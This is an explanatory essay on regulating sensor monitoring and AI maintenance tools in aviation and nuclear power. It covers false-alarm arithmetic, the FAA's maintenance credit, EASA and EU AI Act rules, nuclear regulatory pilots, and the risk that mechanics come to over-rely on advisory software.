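### Alerts added to the existing schedule

Helicopter operators have used vibration monitoring for decades. The offshore oil industry adopted it after a Chinook crashed in the North Sea in 1986, killing all but two of the people on board. Sensors on the gearboxes and shafts record vibration, and software compares it with alert levels or with the same machine's past readings. A damaged gear tooth, for example, adds a small jolt each time its gear turns.

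Monitoring can still miss a fatal fault. In April 2016, a fatigue crack broke a gear in the main gearbox of an H225 helicopter near Turøy, Norway. The helicopter lost its main rotor, and 13 people died. Norwegian investigators concluded that neither the maintenance procedures nor the onboard monitoring systems were likely to detect a crack that grew in that way.

Some newer alert tools learn what healthy equipment looks like. A technical report for the NRC describes one for the periodic tests that US nuclear plants must carry out on equipment in service. The tool trains on sensor readings from normal operation and alerts staff to anything unusual. Normal readings are plentiful, so this avoids the shortage of failure data. But a reading can be unusual without being dangerous, so a change in how the plant runs could set off repeated false alarms.

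#### Why rare faults produce mostly false alerts

Repair shops are changing how they work to balance accuracy and risk, according to Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems*. Operators rarely publish measured detection and false-alarm rates, so the figures below are invented.

Let p be the share of checked components that have a developing fault, d the share of those faults that the software detects, and f the share of healthy components that it wrongly flags. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alert is genuine is

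$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose the software detects 95% of faults and wrongly flags 1% of healthy components. If it checks 100,000 components and ten have a fault, it will find nine or ten of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

| Components with a fault | Share of alerts that are genuine |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
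| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise the same software as "95% accurate" to the operators in every row. Even if the software caught every fault, the share of genuine alerts in the last row would rise only to 1%. For half of those alerts to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall about a hundredfold.

Raising the alert level means the software flags fewer healthy components but misses more faults. Suppose readings from healthy and faulty components follow bell curves of the same width, with centres four standard deviations apart. An alert level that wrongly flags 1% of healthy components catches about 95% of faults. One that wrongly flags only 0.01% catches about 61%, so the software misses about eight times as many faults.

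Requiring two alerts in a row is often better. If the errors are independent, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.01%, while the detection rate falls only to 90%. Nearly half the alerts would then be genuine. This method would not work with a loose sensor, which would give the same false reading twice.

A tool whose alerts are 99% false can still be worth using. If each check costs €500, the operator spends about €53,000 for each fault it finds. That is too much for a conveyor bearing whose failure costs €10,000, but cheap for a fault that could bring down an aircraft. The checks must also rarely cause damage. If one needless check in 100 introduced a new dangerous fault, the crew would create about as many faults as it found.

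### Planning required work

Aer Lingus is deploying an AI maintenance planning platform called AISmartPlan, according to Aviation Week's *Aer Lingus Accelerates AI-Powered Maintenance Planning* (2026). Planning software typically assigns tasks to hangar visits so that the right staff, parts and aircraft are in one place before each task's deadline.

If the deadlines are hard constraints, a bad plan mainly wastes money, but an efficient plan can still use up a safety margin that nobody wrote down. Suppose a part has a limit of 1,000 hours and human planners, allowing for delays, usually replace it at 850. Software that reliably schedules the job at 990 hours obeys the same limit, but for the wearing part in the earlier examples it raises the failure rate by 36%. The operator is entitled to do this if engineers set the limit assuming that crews would use all of it. If they based the limit on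 the service record of parts replaced at 850 hours, the software is keeping parts in service to ages for which there is little evidence.

### Replacing or postponing a required task

Meissner (2025) points out in *Regulatory Pathways to Certifiable CBM Solutions in Aviation* that most aircraft inspections find no defect. Airlines and manufacturers could therefore save a lot of money by using sensors instead. The FAA uses the term *maintenance credit* for cases where an airline relies only on monitoring to judge whether an aircraft is fit to fly and to change maintenance intervals. A simple example is reading tyre pressure from a sensor instead of having a mechanic measure it with a gauge.

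The FAA's *Operational Authorization of Integrated Aircraft Health Management Systems* (2022, with an editorial update in December 2025) describes one acceptable way to get approval.

1. The holder of the aircraft's or the equipment's design approval classifies the monitored system by the consequences of its failure, and obtains FAA approval to use the monitoring for credit. It also sets standards for the data, including how much can be missing.
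2. The airline writes the intended use into its maintenance programme, assigns responsibility for it and trains its staff.
3. The airline gives the FAA at least 90 days' notice, and the FAA issues an authorisation known as D302.

The FAA treats monitoring as critical by default if it fulfils a legal requirement, such as an airworthiness directive or a certification maintenance requirement. When data are missing, mechanics may have to go back to doing the task by hand. Monitoring cannot replace a *required inspection item*, a check by a second person on work that could endanger the aircraft if done badly. The person who decides from the data that an aircraft is fit to fly must hold a mechanic's or repairman's certificate, and the airline remains responsible even if a contractor runs the programme.

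The guidance regulates how a system's output is used and has no separate provisions for machine learning. A neural network and a fixed pressure threshold therefore go through the same approval process, though the network's designers would probably find it harder to show that their system works.

An airline can be more cautious than the manufacturer without going through this approval process. The FAA's example is an operator that removes a brake with 5% of its wear life left instead of 2%, to avoid a more expensive repair. Extra tasks that don't affect airworthiness need no authorisation, but an airline does need it to lengthen a maintenance interval based on monitoring, and the monitoring system must be approved for credit.

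The maintenance schedule for a new aircraft type comes from MSG-3 analysis and can include monitoring as an alternative to a conventional task. The FAA then lets an airline use monitoring data to lengthen or shorten that task's interval through an approved reliability programme. Monitoring that replaces a task should have to pass the same MSG-3 test as the task, whether that test concerns safety or cost.

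The FAA also wants operators to report when monitoring misses a fault it was approved to find, or flags one that the repair shop can't confirm. An operator without its own maintenance surveillance system should have a way to send these reports to the manufacturer and the FAA. If operators pooled the reports, they would have real numbers for the calculation above.

### European proposals for learned software

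In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). A second proposal will connect them to existing aviation regulations, according to EASA's comments in Halldale's trade-press article *Navigating the Runway*. The agency plans at first to limit how critical an AI system's function can be, and to ban learning during operation in safety-related systems. Developers would retrain a model offline and introduce each new version through a documented change.

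The ban lets a maintenance policy build up a failure-free record, which a policy that changed itself every night could never do. But it also means that a policy trained on the wrong load or wear rate stays wrong until somebody notices and approves a correction.

EASA (2026), in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, classifies AI by its relationship to the people who use it. Level 0 AI processes information without a link to a decision. Level 1 AI assists a person, Level 2 AI acts under human oversight, and Level 3 AI acts with little or no human intervention. Software that recommends postponing maintenance would be at Level 1, and software that postpones it while an engineer supervises would be at Level 2.

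EASA treats safety impact as an additional criterion because these levels do not measure danger. A Level 1 tool that advises an engineer to postpone an engine-mount inspection could do far more harm than a Level 3 tool that schedules the replacement of reading lights.

Its test for software tools used by approved organisations is more directly useful. A tool needs qualification, a formal demonstration that it is fit for its purpose, if staff rely on its output in a safety-related activity, but it may not if someone fully and independently verifies that output. An airline could apply this to a planner by having a simple, separate program compare every planned date with its approved limit. The planner could then be as complicated as the airline liked, because the separate program would catch any task scheduled past its limit.

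In June 2026 the agency also published a draft of its technical guidance that covers reinforcement learning and advanced automation for the first time. It accepted comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations take effect in stages. Its definition of a safety component includes components whose failure endangers people's health and safety. High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy.

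These requirements apply to aircraft through separate aviation rules, because Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's main aviation law. EASA describes NPA 2025-07 as its response to the requirements. Once the EU adopts the aviation rules, airlines will have to follow the dates in them.

The original text of the Act set a date of 2 August 2026 for safety components in critical infrastructure, including electricity and gas supply, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so operators may need to check which dates are in force.

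It is less clear which maintenance tools meet the definition. Software that monitors a gas pipeline's pressure and warns of a rupture clearly does. A program that selects which transmission towers a crew should climb is harder to classify, because it affects safety only through the inspections it leaves out. The Camp Fire suggests that leaving out inspections can be enough to endanger people.

### Nuclear regulators

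US and British nuclear regulators mostly apply their existing rules to AI. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewed its regulations and more than 500 guides, and concluded in October 2024 that they were generally sufficient, though some areas might need clearer guidance. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) holds AI to the same principles as any other technology.

The American agency has recently been exploring how closely to examine different monitoring tools. In slides from May 2026, the NRC lists four factors:

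- how important the equipment is to safety
- whether the tool describes the equipment's condition, diagnoses a fault or predicts one
- what follows if the tool malfunctions or prompts the wrong action
- how well proven the technology is

A novel algorithm that predicts when an emergency pump will fail would presumably get a thorough review, while a proven display of a fan's temperature would get very little review. This approach comes from a February 2026 report and is not yet a rule.

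Much of the other work consists of trial exercises. Idaho National Laboratory (2025) described for the NRC how sensors, physical models and machine learning might satisfy the requirement to test safety equipment in service. *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) presents a project that prepares and evaluates a mock submission for an AI safety application. According to Operations Engineer, an early pilot in Britain examined AI for targeted plant maintenance and whether plant data could support claims about structural integrity. In May, ONR (2026) published the findings of a later project on two systems that interpret images or video and might be used in inspection.

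An international pilot considered AI "defining plant maintenance autonomously", according to the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (OECD NEA, 2025). Its next exercise dealt with software that looks for anomalies in live plant data. According to OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, participants concluded that being able to explain an AI system's output is not enough where the safety stakes are high. They also wanted to keep several independent layers of protection. One option is to have fixed rules or a physical model corroborate the AI's output, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026).

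I think they are right about explanations. Boeing's three reasons for considering the MD-11's bearing harmless were perfectly easy to understand.

### The complaint that approval is too slow

Rajamani writes in *Guidance for the Certification and Continued Airworthiness of IVHM Functions for Aviation* that the need for certification has held back health monitoring in commercial aviation. A health monitoring system spans several aircraft systems and often computers on the ground, and there has been little guidance on certifying the whole. The engineering standards body SAE has since published a checklist for obtaining certified credit, with examples of successful applications, and Rajamani also considers recent developments encouraging. The stronger complaint in the presentation *Regulatory Aspects for Health Management in Aviation*, that regulators, operators and manufacturers still do not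 recognise such credit, therefore looks overstated now.

Delays in getting permission to drop inspections can reduce safety as well as cost money. An operator may add alerts while it waits, but the savings from dropping inspections often pay for the sensors. Suppose monitoring costs an airline €50,000 a year, prevents €20,000 of failures and would replace €80,000 of inspections. The airline would gain €50,000 a year from monitoring if it could drop the inspections, but lose €30,000 if it couldn't. Without permission, it probably won't install the sensors, and the failures will continue. Some inspections also damage the equipment, so continuing them while waiting for permission reduces safety too.

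Approval for more independent software may take much longer. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no Level 2 approvals before 2035. AI has been improving much faster than that timetable implies. This justifies speeding up the paperwork more than the trials, because a better algorithm doesn't shorten the time needed to observe how real parts fail.

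### Advisory tools that gain authority

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers and that AI in maintenance should meet the same certification standards as any other aviation system. Requiring an engineer to approve every recommendation may not ensure that humans make the decisions. EASA warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, because people may trust a system too much or too little.

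Relying on an advisory tool can make inspections worse than having no tool. Suppose a mechanic finds 90% of cracks and the software finds 80%. If they work independently, together they miss 2%. If the mechanic looks carefully only where the software has raised an alert, they catch only the cracks that both would have found. They then miss 28%, nearly three times the 10% that the mechanic would miss alone. Their formal roles are the same in both cases, since the software only advises and the mechanic signs for every inspection.

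This can happen without anyone being lazy. A mechanic who has found no faults in 500 components that the software passed has good reason to spend less time on the next one, and a manager who sees the same record may cut the hours for the job. But when faults are rare, both would see a record like this even if the software detected nothing.

Nuclear News reports that participants in the nuclear exercise also worried about people losing their skills. Losing these skills would undermine the FAA's fallback of returning to manual inspection when data are missing, because that works only if the airline still employs people who can do it well.

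Operators can measure fairly cheaply how much mechanics rely on the software. They can have mechanics record their findings before seeing its recommendation, or occasionally give them a part with a known crack that the software has marked as sound. If mechanics miss more cracks on parts the software has passed than on parts it has not assessed, the tool already has more authority than it was approved to have. EASA's test for software tools should then apply in full, because a mechanic who signs off without looking at the part has not independently verified the software's result.
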